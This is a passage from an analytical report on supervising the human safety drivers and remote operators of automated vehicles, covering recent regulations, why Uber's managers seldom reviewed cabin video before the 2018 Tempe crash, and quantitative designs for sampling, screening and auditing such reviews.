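None of these documents is law, so a company commits no offence by ignoring them, though an injured person's lawyer could cite this as evidence of carelessness. They can gain some force indirectly when a regulator refers to good practice in its own rules, as California now does.

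### California's regulations of 2026

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published its new autonomous vehicle rules for comment in April 2025, revised them twice and adopted them a year later. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) calls them the most comprehensive in the country.

California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires a test driver to sit in the driver's seat, monitor the surroundings, supervise both the vehicle and the automated driving system, and be able to take over immediately. The company must certify to the department that each driver is competent. It must also keep a training programme for test drivers and give the department a course outline, as the 2024 version in Justia's *California Code of Regulations* already required. If the company changes the programme, it must now submit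 a revised permit application.

The more important addition is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. A company needs one even when it tests with a driver at the wheel. In the safety case, the company must explain how it manages risks and describe its safety management system, including the four components that the NTSB urged Uber to adopt. It must give examples of safety incidents it has detected and say what it did about them. It must also address each area "in accordance with relevant standards and best practices", which gives the department a reason to ask whether the company follows the industry's guidance on test drivers.

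The regulation's list of what a safety case must cover does not mention cabin cameras or set how often a company must review footage. But a company can only give examples of incidents it has found, and an official who knows the Tempe case could ask how the company looks for inattentive drivers. The department may consult outside experts, and it must refuse a permit if the company fails to correct a deficient application. These provisions are close to what the NTSB wanted from Arizona.

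Officials will mostly read companies' descriptions, though. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that companies need not submit all their supporting evidence, because it may be "highly technical and voluminous". A company could therefore describe a programme of video reviews without submitting the log that shows whether anyone carried them out.

California also changed what companies report while testing. They used to report every time the automated mode was switched off, including precautionary takeovers. The department dropped this requirement because the reports gave little insight into safety. It now asks companies to report when a test driver takes over because a failure prevents the system from driving reliably. The new measure should be more informative about the software, but it is no better at revealing poor supervision because it counts only the failures that drivers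 respond to. If a driver misses a failure and happens not to crash, the failure is not counted, so an inattentive crew could report fewer failures than an alert one.

The rules are more concrete for remote workers. A company that wants to test or deploy a vehicle without a driver must describe how it trains these workers and state the average and maximum communication delay between them and the vehicle.

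### Private cars in the United States and Europe

After the two BlueCruise crashes, NTSB (2026) addressed one recommendation to the Department of Transportation and three new ones to NHTSA, all about partial automation in general. It wants:

- the department to issue guidelines for carmakers on keeping drivers engaged, preventing misuse and limiting the speeds at which these systems work;
- new cars to notify the manufacturer automatically of any crash that it would have to report to NHTSA;
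- crash recorders to store whether partial automation was available and engaged, what alerts the driver received and whether any part of the system had a fault;
- driver monitoring systems in every new car with partial automation to have the improvements the Board asked Ford to make, such as warnings about short glances that add up.

Some items on this list update earlier requests. The Board first asked for standard data on automated control systems in 2017, after a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida. It has now closed those requests as "unacceptable action" and replaced them. In 2020, it asked for performance standards on driver monitoring and then a requirement to meet them. It closed these two requests as acceptable but superseded, and the new recommendation specifies what a monitoring system must be able to detect.

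Even if NHTSA accepted everything, no carmaker would have to review how its customers behave on ordinary drives. The company would be notified only after a crash, and the recorder would preserve data for investigators. Monitoring would rely entirely on real-time alerts. That is defensible for private cars, given their occupants' privacy, but the design of the alerts would matter more because nothing else would catch a driver's bad habits.

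NHTSA has tended to wait for evidence of a defect before acting. In 2017 the Board asked it to verify that carmakers restrict partial automation to suitable conditions. According to Sumwalt, NHTSA answered that it had no plans to develop a method for this and would use its powers if a defect trend emerged. Sumwalt called this reactive and misguided. In its letters of April 2026, the Board requested replies within 90 days. In July, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was developing safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. Those requirements would not address how well a partly automated car monitors its driver.

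Testifying to a House subcommittee on behalf of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, Brooks (2026) argued that federal programmes for automated vehicles should include Level 2 cars. Brooks said these had been implicated in far more deaths and injuries over the past decade than Levels 3, 4 and 5 combined. There are also far more Level 2 cars on the road, so the comparison is weak evidence of which is more dangerous per mile, but the number of deaths and injuries is a good reason to include Level 2 in the rules.

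The European Union's General Safety Regulation requires cars to monitor drivers and warn them when they are distracted, from July 2024 for newly approved models and from July 2026 for all new cars. The warning system must process data in a closed loop, keep only what it needs to give warnings, delete it immediately after processing and never make it available to third parties. A carmaker therefore cannot use the system to build a record of a driver's habits. European lawmakers have in effect chosen alerts over retrospective review, while American regulators have so far required neither.

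### Bills in Congress

Two 2026 bills would create federal rules for automated vehicles, but neither has become law. One, the SELF DRIVE Act, would set safety standards and override state laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). A House subcommittee advanced it by 12 votes to 11 in February, and The Lobby News' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) records no later step.

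The version of the bill described in FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs* (2026) would give companies 30 days after a crash, or 10 days after learning of it, to report it to a national database. It would also stop states from passing laws that "prohibit in whole or in part" the sale or introduction of automated driving systems. Courts might have to decide whether California's permit conditions count as such a prohibition. If courts ruled that they do, companies could escape the strictest American rules on test drivers before any federal equivalent existed.

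The BUILD America 250 Act, a large transport bill, covers trucks and includes provisions on human supervisors. A House committee approved it by 62 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it, so the headline of Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026) is misleading. Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026) predicts that Congress will extend the existing law. It is unclear whether the next Congress will revive the bill or start again.

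Under the bill, remote drivers and people who serve as a fallback would need the proper truck licence and would have to work in the United States. Holland & Knight (2026) adds that time spent monitoring an automated truck would count as driving time under the federal limits on working hours. This would stop companies from treating monitoring as rest, but the limits are generous for such a monotonous task. Freight drivers may drive for 11 hours in a shift, nearly three times the daily limit Uber set for its operators after Tempe, with a half-hour break required after 8 hours. NTSB (2023) had already urged the truck safety regulator to examine whether the existing limits suit people who monitor automation, including how often they need breaks.

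### How much to prescribe

The truck bill would have manufacturers certify their own systems through a safety case. FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework* compares this to how they already certify the rest of the vehicle. Marc Scribner, a policy analyst at the free-market Reason Foundation, supports this approach and says in *House Transportation Bill Eliminates Obscure Rule That Effectively Bans Driverless Trucks* (2026) that there is no agreement yet on the right performance standard or how to test it. California's DMV likewise recognises that no single standard covers automated driving, and lets companies explain which ones they used.

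Detailed rules also risk making a poor method mandatory. A few years ago most carmakers judged attention by whether the driver was touching the wheel, which the NTSB considers inadequate. A rule written then might have required every car to have a wheel sensor and given companies little reason to install cameras. Supervisors' jobs also differ, so a rule on gaze would suit a test driver but would do little to catch a remote worker who gives a wrong answer while looking at the screen.

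The main argument for binding rules is how companies behaved without them. Two years after the Tempe crash, most permit holders in California had not filed a voluntary assessment, and Uber overhauled its oversight only after its car killed someone. Reviewing footage costs money every week, and a company that skips it will usually see no difference in its results. In 2023, the NTSB told the truck regulator that NHTSA was failing to provide the safeguards needed for public-road testing because it neither required nor evaluated the assessments.

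Scribner's objection is strong for judging whether software drives safely enough, but much weaker for the oversight of employees, because counting the shifts a company reviewed last month doesn't require an agreed measure of safe driving. A regulator could require companies to log every review, including those that find nothing, and report the totals, while letting them choose the cameras, software and sampling method.

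A company could easily comply with such a rule by opening each file for only a few seconds, so the regulator would occasionally have to watch some of the same footage and compare what it saw with the company reviewers' notes.

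## Why recordings go unreviewed

Uber's line managers in Tempe rarely opened the cabin video that the test cars recorded. The NTSB attributed this to an inadequate safety culture, which is a fair description of the company but does not explain why the managers didn't look. Former staff told reporters that managers were busy with a steep rise in test mileage and did not want operators to feel spied on. Company records also show that checking on operators was nobody's main job. Other explanations, such as a fear of what the footage might prove in court, are inferences. Simple arithmetic rules out the most obvious one, that watching video takes too much labour.

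### The cost of watching

No company could watch all the footage it records. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, Vasquez had driven test vehicles for a total of 234 hours. That is about 7 hours a week since she finished training in July 2017, or 11 if she did all of it after she began working alone in October. If her colleagues drove as much, Tempe's 254 operators produced between 1,800 and 2,900 hours of driving footage a week. The 16 line managers, working 40 hours each, had a total of 640 hours a week.

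Spot-checks take far less time than full review. Watching five minutes of video per operator per week would take about 21 hours, or 1.3 hours for each line manager, and would cover roughly 1 percent of the footage. Somebody also has to find the file, write a note and talk to the operator if there is a problem. If that adds ten minutes per clip, the total rises to about 64 hours a week. Each manager would then lose 4 hours, or a tenth of the working week, which is a noticeable loss for someone already busy.

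But Uber could have had two other people review the recordings. Operators earned about $20 to $24 an hour, according to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022). At the top of that range, 64 hours of reviewing would have cost around $1,500 a week, less than 1 percent of what Uber paid the operators. Showing each operator one five-minute clip a week would have taken about a tenth of the time managers already spent on debriefs.

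The labour of reviewing recordings is a better explanation at Ford, whose customers have driven a billion hands-free miles, than at SK Travel, which operated the business jet that crashed in Bedford. A single memory card held the data from all 176 take-offs, and nobody looked at it. The long-haul carrier in the trucking trials spent less than half an hour a week on coaching sessions. Companies have to sample because there is so much footage, but that does not explain why Uber sampled so little.

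### How much a small sample can catch

Reviewing recordings for five minutes a week would still be a waste of time if it almost never caught anyone. Let *p* be the probability that a randomly chosen clip of an operator shows phone use. The probability that none of *n* independent clips shows it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Light sampling usually catches operators who lapse habitually but often misses those who lapse now and then. A reviewer who watches one clip a week has a 97 percent chance of catching, within ten weeks, an operator who lapses in 30 percent of clips. For an operator who lapses in 5 percent of clips, the chance is only 40 percent. Raising it to 95 percent would take 59 clips, or more than a year, which is longer than Vasquez worked for Uber.

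These figures depend on the reviewer recognising phone use, the operator behaving the same way from week to week, and the clips being independent. Recognising phone use was not straightforward in Tempe because the bottom of the console was out of the camera's view. Operators who know about the checks may change their behaviour, and clips from the same trip are not independent. Suppose an operator watches a phone throughout three trips in ten and never touches it on the others. Ten clips from ten different trips catch this operator 97 percent of the time. Ten clips from a single trip do so only 30 percent of the time, because either all of them show phone use or none do.

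The crash recording does not give a value for *p* either, because nobody knows how typical that trip was. A reviewer watching one clip a week would have caught Vasquez within a month or so if she looked down as much on most nights, but would probably have found nothing if that night was exceptional.

The company could still have learned that it had a problem without catching any particular operator. Reviewing one clip per operator each week would cover 254 clips. If 1 percent of them showed phone use, managers would find two or three cases a week on average, with a 92 percent chance of finding at least one in any given week. In about seven weeks they would find 18 cases, as many as Uber recorded in eleven months, though some might involve the same person.

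### The missing denominator

Uber could not have made such a comparison itself, because it recorded a check only if the check found an infraction. The number of infractions found is the number of checks multiplied by the share of checks that find one. A company that records only the infractions cannot work out how many checks it made or what share of them found an infraction.

The table shows three imaginary companies with 30,000 shifts each, assuming that every check covers one shift and every infraction involves a different operator.

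| Checks made | Share of checks that find phone use | Share of shifts checked | Infractions logged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30% | 0.2% | 18 |
| 360 | 5% | 1.2% | 18 |
| 1,800 | 1% | 6% | 18 |

The first and third companies have identical logs, even though the first has a serious phone problem and almost no oversight, while the third has a small problem and reasonably active oversight. Adding the number of checks to the logs would fix this only if managers chose the shifts at random, and Uber's managers mostly did not.

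A company that records infractions but not the number of reviews can miss a decline in reviewing. If managers make half as many checks, they will find roughly half as many infractions, and an executive who sees only the infractions may conclude that operators are behaving better. A manager who has watched nothing submits the same blank record as one who has watched 50 clips and found no infractions. Reviews can therefore stop without anyone deciding to stop them and without any reported figure getting worse. This helps to explain why Uber tolerated so little reviewing for so long, though not why its managers watched so little.

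Incomplete counts can mislead outsiders too. In the days after the crash, an Uber spokesperson told CityLab (2018) that the company had fired roughly a dozen operators for using phones at work. That number could equally reflect strict enforcement or a great deal of phone use and very few checks.

### Mileage and managers' time

The best direct evidence on why reviews were rare comes from former Uber employees, who told Wired that throughout 2017 company leaders wanted operators to "crush miles". Jonathan Barentine, who trained the operators, called the goals "pretty purposely outrageous". By late 2017 Uber was boasting of 84,000 miles a week. Wired reports that spot-checks were infrequent because of busy schedules and the growth in mileage. Barentine said that regular checks, ride-alongs and improvement plans for weak performers seemed to fall away in Tempe.

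CityLab's account differs slightly. Ryan Kelley, a former operator in Pittsburgh, said that operators never had mileage goals but that some managers pressed him to cover distance and skip breaks. Uber replied that operators could rest as often as they needed. Kelley had a grievance, since Uber had dismissed him for rolling through a stop sign, which he disputes. But his account is compatible with the earlier one if the targets applied to a whole site. In that case the pressure would have fallen mainly on line managers, who were also meant to check the video.

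Watching a clip after a shift does not reduce the number of miles a company's vehicles drive, so pressure for mileage can only have reduced reviewing indirectly, by taking up managers' time or by making them reluctant to lose operators. Uber's drug tests offer some evidence that growth crowded out checks in general. NTSB investigators found that only employees who started in or before May 2017 had taken a drug test before starting work. CityLab describes a hiring surge, concentrated in Arizona, over the nine months before the March 2018 crash, starting around June 2017. Uber therefore seems to have stopped testing recruits at about the time it began to hire them quickly. The timing suggests a connection but does not prove one, particularly as the company applied its drug policy differently from one site to another.

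Competition cannot have made the neglect inevitable. Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive until 2017, saw robotaxis as a contest for survival, above all with Google. Google's sister company Waymo faced the same competition. It also had test drivers working alone at night until one reportedly fell asleep, but it later described a scheme in which trained raters check every driver. SK Travel was not running tests, so test mileage cannot explain what happened there.

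### Nobody answerable for the footage

Uber did review other records after the fact. When it removed the second operator, it told CityLab that staff could use the logs to note what had happened around the car at each intervention after it returned to base. Wired interviewed a former triage analyst whose job was to review incidents that operators had flagged. Engineers were waiting for the results of this work, as they were with the road footage, but no colleague was held up if a line manager skipped a week of cabin video.

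Uber evidently installed its cabin camera to supervise drivers but did not use it that way. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* on the Tempe crash describes it as a camera "to monitor the vehicle operator". Uber is therefore an exception to the common explanation that companies install cameras for engineering or crash evidence and so don't think of them as a tool for supervision. That explanation is broadly true of Ford's telemetry, which the company collected to improve BlueCruise.

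No one at Uber was accountable for making sure the reviews happened. Sixteen line managers could make checks alongside their other work. The division had a technical team for the safety of the system but no equivalent for its operations. After the crash, outside reviewers advised it to appoint a senior manager for operational safety. They also told managers to verify that every position had a complete and up-to-date job description, which suggests that responsibilities had been unclear.

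The explanation that nobody was responsible for reviewing the recordings fits the other cases better than its rivals do. SK Travel had given nobody the job of reviewing flights. In the NIOSH trucking trial, managers knew that researchers were counting their coaching sessions, and they coached most of the drivers they were supposed to. Airlines employ analysts to go through flight data. But the explanation is incomplete, because a company that valued these reviews would have put somebody in charge of them. The most likely reason Uber had not done so is that its leaders were asking for something else.

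### Reluctance to spy on operators

Explaining why nobody watched operators live, a Tempe supervisor told Wired, "We didn't want the operators thinking that we were just spying on them". The supervisor said that managers mostly trusted operators to police themselves. These remarks were not about why managers seldom looked at recordings afterwards, but a manager who worried about seeming to spy would probably also have hesitated to open a recording without cause.

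Vasquez had signed an authorisation for video, so Uber had permission to film. But several operators told Wired how much they had valued the trust and latitude they had at work, and a manager who liked that atmosphere might well have worried that reviewing the footage would spoil it. Railway unions have objected more strongly to cab cameras. Airlines, however, have dealt with similar objections by agreement and still analyse every flight. Such objections affect who sees the data and what managers may do with it more than whether anybody analyses it.

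Uber's alternative, encouraging operators to report themselves and one another, was hardly gentler. The company fired Flavio Beltran, who had designed its poster against phone use, after a colleague driving past saw him photographing a plane's trail from his test car. Operators might well prefer having a manager review a random five minutes of everyone's footage to working among colleagues who might report them.

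### The consequences of finding a violation

Reviewing footage can also create legal risk for a company, which may make it seem safer not to look. In the United States, an employer that knows a worker is dangerous and keeps them in the job may be liable if the worker then hurts somebody. A manager who watches a clip of a driver using a phone has that knowledge, and a lawyer may later obtain the clip.

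No published document shows that Uber reasoned in this way. The closest evidence is a recorded phone call in which a technical programme manager told Tempe police that the company was "very clever about liability as opposed to being smart about responsibility". That was one insider's general opinion, not a comment on cabin video in particular. Uber's records suggest otherwise. A company worried about lawsuits would want proof of its clean checks and as little as possible in writing about violations. Uber instead kept records of violations rather than clean checks, including a record that it had retained nine operators it had caught with phones.

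Deliberate ignorance is a doubtful defence because a court may also consider what the employer should have known. A company that filmed every shift will struggle to argue that it had no way of finding out. But concerns about liability do sometimes stop people from examining footage. In the NIOSH trial, they led the camera vendor to refuse to rate clips of collisions.

The duty to dismiss offenders may have deterred managers from reviewing recordings more than the law did. Under Uber's disciplinary scheme, phone use meant dismissal. Suppose managers had reviewed one clip per operator per week and 5 percent had shown phone use. In the first week they would have had to fire about 13 people, each with at least three weeks' training. They could not have kept that up while trying to increase mileage, so they would have had to soften the rule or stop looking. Uber's records show that it softened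 the rule, at least for nine operators. The idea that managers also avoided reviewing recordings is a guess.

Adam Caplinger's case illustrates another drawback of the penalty. On his first day alone in a test car in Pittsburgh, he took a photo at a red light and reported himself. Managers then showed him the cabin video, in which he kept typing after the car had moved off. He had no memory of this, so even an honest report would have left it out. The managers told him they had to set an example and fired him. Uber's checks depended on self-reports like his, but any colleague who heard the story had good reason not to make one.

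### Uneventful drives and the acceptance of incidents

As test cars improve, managers as well as operators may stop expecting trouble. In one week of March 2017, Uber's cars averaged 0.67 miles between interventions on one loop in Tempe, according to figures cited by CityLab. A former operator on the crash loop, whom Uber dismissed in early 2018, said he could go an hour or two without having to take the wheel. By the time of the crash, the fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times.

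A manager who did review clips might soon have lost interest. If phone use appeared in 1 percent of clips, a manager who checked one clip a week from each of 16 operators would find nothing in 85 percent of weeks. Unless someone added up the results, each of the site's 16 managers could sincerely report that the checks were a waste of time, even though together they were finding two or three violations a week.

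That is a plausible account of how reviewing might stop, but no Uber manager is on record as saying that it felt pointless, and not everybody at Uber found the driving uneventful. Robbie Miller, the manager who emailed executives a warning five days before the crash, also described a near-crash from November 2017 in that email. He had written a report on it and urged colleagues to investigate. According to Packt's *Uber manager warned the leadership team of the inadequacy of safety procedures*, they ignored the report and told him that "incidents like that happen all of the time". If so, warning signs were so common that people had stopped treating them as warnings.

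The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. A seal in one of the booster rockets had failed. Engineers had found damage to the seals after earlier flights, but because the shuttle had returned safely each time, they judged the damage acceptable and applied that new standard to the next flight. In Vaughan's account, they mostly followed NASA's procedures, so the organisation could come to take a risk it would once have refused without anyone knowingly breaking a rule.

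The parallel with Uber is closest for Miller's near-crash, which colleagues seem to have dismissed because similar things had happened before without serious harm. It is looser for the cabin video. NASA's engineers recovered the boosters, examined the seals and argued about what they saw, whereas Uber's managers could not grow used to what the recordings showed because they mostly had not watched them. Skipping the checks may have become normal instead, but only if regular checks had once existed, and the main evidence for that is Barentine's recollection.

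Hindsight is also a problem, because after a disaster an investigator can nearly always find a series of small compromises that led up to it. Many organisations make similar compromises and never have a disaster, but few people study those organisations. Vaughan's work is therefore a good guide to how standards can slip, but a company cannot use it to estimate how likely its own compromises are to end in a crash.

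### Policies for outsiders

The last explanation is that a company gets most of the benefit of a policy from having it, whether or not anyone carries it out. In the classic account, *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt formal structures partly because society expects them to, and gain legitimacy and resources by doing so. To protect that legitimacy, organisations separate the formal structure from daily work, which sociologists call decoupling. They rely on "a logic of confidence and good faith" instead of inspection. The Tempe supervisor's trust in operators to police themselves was very similar.

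Meyer and Rowan contrast such organisations with those shaped mainly by the demands of technical production. Uber's test division resembled both kinds in some ways. It inspected its software closely, since a fault would show up in the car's driving, but largely trusted the operators to pay attention.

It is hard to believe that Uber wrote its policy of spot-checks mainly for show, because almost no outsider could demand one before the crash in March 2018. Arizona did not ask companies that tested with a person in the car for any safety plan, and Uber filed its first voluntary federal assessment only after the crash. The theory that companies write such policies for show fits SK Travel better. It passed an industry audit of its safety management system while its pilots were skipping the checks that their manual required. The theory may also fit the remote operations companies that assured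 Senator Markey they audit their workers "regularly", although outsiders cannot tell how closely practice matches those assurances.

Bromley and Powell's *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012) adds a second kind of gap, in which an organisation carries out its policy faithfully but does not achieve what the policy was for. This is more likely where results are hard to measure. Ford's driver-monitoring software, for example, ran as designed on both fatal drives and rated both drivers attentive. A company that closes the first gap by making managers watch video every week may still have the second if the managers watch for the wrong thing or never act on what they find.

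A gap between policy and practice can arise unplanned, so it is not necessarily hypocrisy. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews and found that companies under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local staff responded without coordination across the firm, the gap could be intentional or could emerge without anyone planning it. Large multinationals answering to outside critics are not much like a test site in Tempe, but the evidence from Uber still looks more like muddling through than faking it, with too few people, conflicting demands and checks that gradually lapsed.

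After the crash, CityLab listed spot-checks of cabin footage among the ways Uber monitored its operators. That accurately described the policy, but the company's spokesperson may not have known how rarely managers followed it.

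## How to design oversight that is carried out

Uber's checks on its operators could lapse without anyone noticing, because a week without reviews left the same record as a week without violations. To avoid this, a company has to make a missed review as obvious as a missed shift and keep the amount of video small enough for someone to watch. No published trial appears to have tested such a complete scheme on people who supervise automated cars. The evidence for its parts comes from trucks, airlines, laboratories and the crashes themselves, and some of it is weak.

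### Who reviews, and what happens next

The company should make one person responsible for the reviews, and that person should not report to anyone who needs the test miles. Uber separated reviewing from testing after the Tempe crash. According to the NTSB, it also let any employee ask for testing to be suspended over a safety concern, so a reviewer could do this if a manager ignored a warning. This separation is harder at a firm as small as SK Travel, where one of the two pilots enforced the rules. A company like that could pay an outsider to review a few recordings each month.

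The reviewer should log every clip they watch, including those that show no lapse, and record why it was chosen. The company can then use the randomly chosen clips to estimate how often lapses occur, and the total number of clips to check whether anyone is still reviewing.

Each step also needs a deadline. The Virginia Tech study of truck fleets supports a one-week limit for coaching. In serious cases, such as when the video shows an operator holding a phone, the line manager should talk to the operator before their next drive.

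For most lapses, the company should take no action beyond that conversation. The best truck trial and the airlines' agreements with their pilots support this approach, whereas Uber's rule of automatic dismissal gave operators a reason to hide phone use. A few acts, such as streaming a show or covering the camera, still justify taking someone off the road after a first offence. The company should list these exceptions before it reviews any recordings.

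### Alerts, triggers and random samples

A real-time alert can interrupt a lapse, and a later review can show why the same person keeps having them. Fatigue events at the Australian truck company fell most when people followed up the alarms. Reviewers can also find faults in the alerts. The NTSB wants Ford's software to add up short glances away from the road, and a test company could do this for each operator over a whole week, whether or not an alert sounded.

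The company needs both software triggers and random sampling to choose which clips to review. Suppose an operator drives for 20 hours a week and makes one five-minute phone call in that time. Five random one-minute clips from that week have only about a 2 percent chance of including any of the call. Software that monitors the whole drive is much more likely to catch it, but can't flag what it doesn't recognise, such as a phone held in line with the road.

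The random sample shows how much the software misses. Five clips per operator come to 400 a week. If 1 percent show a lapse, the reviewer finds about four lapses a week, or 52 in a quarter, and can check how many of them the software had flagged. One week's lapses are too few to judge the software by, but a quarter's are enough to distinguish a system that catches nearly every lapse from one that catches half.

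### What screening software can recognise

Published accuracy figures for driver monitoring vary widely with the video used for testing. *A Review Paper of the Effects of Distinct Modalities and ML Techniques* (2025) describes a system that classified distraction with 95.6 percent accuracy at 90 frames a second. It was tested on a standard set of dashboard-camera images with only ten categories, and the review warns that such systems often do poorly on data from other sources.

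Ordinary driving is harder. In *A Contextual Analysis of Driver-Facing and Dual-View Video Inputs for Distraction Detection*, Dontoh, Ivey and Aboah (2025) trained three video models to sort five-second clips from recorders in private cars into six categories, including normal driving, personal grooming and a turned head. With the driver's camera alone, the models classified between 43 and 55 percent of clips correctly. An alarm built on them might be wrong less often than this suggests, because confusing grooming with adjusting the radio counts as an error even though both are distractions. The categories did not include phone use.

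The task is difficult partly because a driver who turns to check on a pedestrian looks much like one who turns to look at a shop. The people who labelled the clips could see both the driver and the road. Giving the models both views raised the accuracy of one by 9.8 percentage points but lowered the accuracy of the other two by 7.2 and 2.0 points. A company should therefore show its human reviewers both views, even if its software works better with one.

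Newer software can describe a video in words, which might let a reviewer search a week of footage for a phone on someone's lap. *Vision-language Models for Driver Monitoring Systems* (Lerch, Mulugurthi and colleagues, 2026) reports that three such models could not reliably describe fine details of what drivers were doing. Training one of them on detailed descriptions of driver actions raised its score, as judged by another language model, from 66 to 76 on a separate set of videos. The three models are older than the best general models of late 2026, which may do better. A company can check by running a newer model on a few hundred of its own clips that people have already labelled.

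Drowsiness is easier to detect in some ways, because closed eyes look much the same in any car. In *A Real-Time Driver Drowsiness Detection System Using MediaPipe and Eye Aspect Ratio* (2025), a program using an ordinary webcam gave false alarms in 6 percent of cases and missed drowsiness in about 3 percent. Only ten people took part, at a computer in good light, and some false alarms occurred when they looked down. In Waymo's framework, Favaro and colleagues suggest checking such software on the road by comparing its output with drivers' own reports of sleepiness from around the same time.

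### How false alarms fill the queue

Even at those favourable error rates, the software would flag more clips than a reviewer could handle. The hypothetical fleet drives 1,600 hours a week, which produces 96,000 one-minute clips. Let *p* be the share of clips that show a real lapse, *t* the share of real lapses that the software flags, and *f* the share of clean clips that it flags by mistake. Of *N* clips, *N*[*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*] reach a human, and the share of those that show a real lapse is *pt* / [*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*].

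The first row of the table assumes that 1 percent of clips show a real lapse and applies the webcam program's error rates to each clip. The other rows change one or more of these assumptions.

| Real lapses (*p*) | Lapses flagged (*t*) | False alarms (*f*) | Real clips in queue | False clips in queue | Share real | Hours to watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 6% | 931 | 5,702 | 14% | 111 |
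| 0.1% | 97% | 6% | 93 | 5,754 | 1.6% | 97 |
| 1% | 97% | 1% | 931 | 950 | 49% | 31 |
| 1% | 50% | 0.1% | 480 | 95 | 83% | 10 |

In the first row, the queue would occupy nearly three full-time reviewers, and six in seven clips would show nothing wrong. The second row is worse, even though the operators' lapses have fallen by 90 percent. The queue has shrunk by only 12 percent because nearly all of it was false alarms, and a reviewer who dismissed every clip without watching it would now be right more than 98 percent of the time.

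Reviewers learn to ignore a queue when each careless dismissal saves a minute and almost always turns out to be correct. They get faster and less careful. A related problem is the low-prevalence effect, in which people searching for something rare often miss it when it appears. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) notes that airports counter this effect by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays that baggage screeners see, which makes threats less rare.

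A company can also make the software stricter about what it flags. In the last row, the software misses half of all lapses, but a reviewer can watch the whole queue in 10 hours and will find a real problem in most clips. This is usually the better choice, because software that catches half of the lapses at random will almost always flag an operator who has ten of them in a week. But the software may miss some kinds of lapse every time, such as the use of a phone that the camera can't see, which is another reason to keep the random sample.

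### Checks on the reviewers

Reviewers have to stay attentive through long stretches of dull video, much as operators do on the road, so they need checking too. One way to check them is to add old clips with known lapses to the queue. If a reviewer finds 15 out of 20 in a week, the best estimate is that they catch 75 percent of lapses, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 51 to 91 percent, so one bad week is poor grounds for criticism. After four weeks at the same rate, with 60 found out of 80, the interval narrows to between 64 and 84 percent.

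A second reviewer can also watch some of the same clips. Cymek tested whether it matters if the second person sees the first one's verdict. In each of two experiments, about 20 people searched simulated mammograms for rare targets alone, and 40 worked in pairs, one after the other. When the second person could not see the first one's marks, neither put in less effort. The pairs found more targets than people working alone but also raised more false alarms.

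When the second person could see the first person's marks, they spent significantly less time searching. They still found as many targets as the first person and raised fewer false alarms. In earlier experiments with a quality-control task, however, second checkers who saw the first result checked less and caught fewer defects. It is safer to hide the first result, as Waymo's framework does for its raters, and reveal it only when the two have to settle a disagreement.

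### A second person in the car

Companies often respond to a lapse by adding a second person to watch, as Waymo and Uber both did in 2018. People who know that someone else is watching may relax, which reduces the benefit. If one person notices 70 percent of problems, two people who work independently should notice 1 − 0.3², or 91 percent. But if each relaxes and notices only 45 percent, the pair notices about 70 percent, no better than one person alone.

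People seem to monitor automation less closely when someone else is watching too. Cymek cites two aviation studies in which teams of two detected no more autopilot failures than individuals did. In studies of a chemical-plant task, people checked the automation less often when they had a partner, and in one of those studies the pair together checked no more than one person did alone. These tasks resemble a test drive more closely than reading mammograms does, because both people watch at the same time. Favaro and colleagues add that a co-driver whose only job is to watch the driver also has trouble staying alert.

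A second operator probably helps most by taking over a distracting task, such as using Uber's tablet, even if they never spot a hazard. Having a second operator is a poor reason to review less of the video.

### Shorter stints and active tasks

Short stints are easier to justify than any particular length. Uber's later limit of two hours seems long, given that people in the 1993 flight simulation lasted about 20 minutes and Google's volunteers grew careless on half-hour drives. But neither group was made up of trained operators working a full shift, and changing drivers every half hour would be awkward for a company with one person in each car.

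A company can look for the point at which its own operators' attention declines by comparing gaze records from the first and last half hours of each stint. These records cover every minute, whereas random clips would turn up too few lapses to show a difference quickly. If operators spend twice as long looking away after an hour, the company should schedule the break earlier.

Active tasks, such as the in-car questions in Waymo's framework, are meant to keep the driver busy enough to stay alert. Favaro and colleagues base the questions on the long-standing finding that people perform best with moderate stimulation. The questions are played aloud so the driver can keep watching the road, whereas Uber's tablet required drivers to look away from it. Because the benefit is brief, such tasks can supplement breaks but not replace them.

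### Planned test events

Gaze data shows where an operator looked but not whether they understood what they saw. Favaro and colleagues cite research in which drivers who were looking at a threat with their hands on the wheel still failed to act, because they expected the car to deal with it. The company has to present operators with a problem to find out whether they would notice it.

Some companies already stage faults or hazards when they train operators. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) recommends closed-course exercises in which instructors deliberately introduce faults, along with tests of general awareness and attention. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had trainees practise with motorised dummies in place of pedestrians. But trainees on a closed course expect something to happen, unlike an operator on a familiar route.

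Tests on public roads have to be harmless, because making a car drive badly in traffic would create the danger that the operator is there to prevent. The company could instead show a small light at the edge of the windscreen, or park a marked car beside the route and ask operators to report it. If the 80 operators each had two such tests a week and together noticed 144 of the 160, the detection rate would be 90 percent, with a margin of about 5 points either way.

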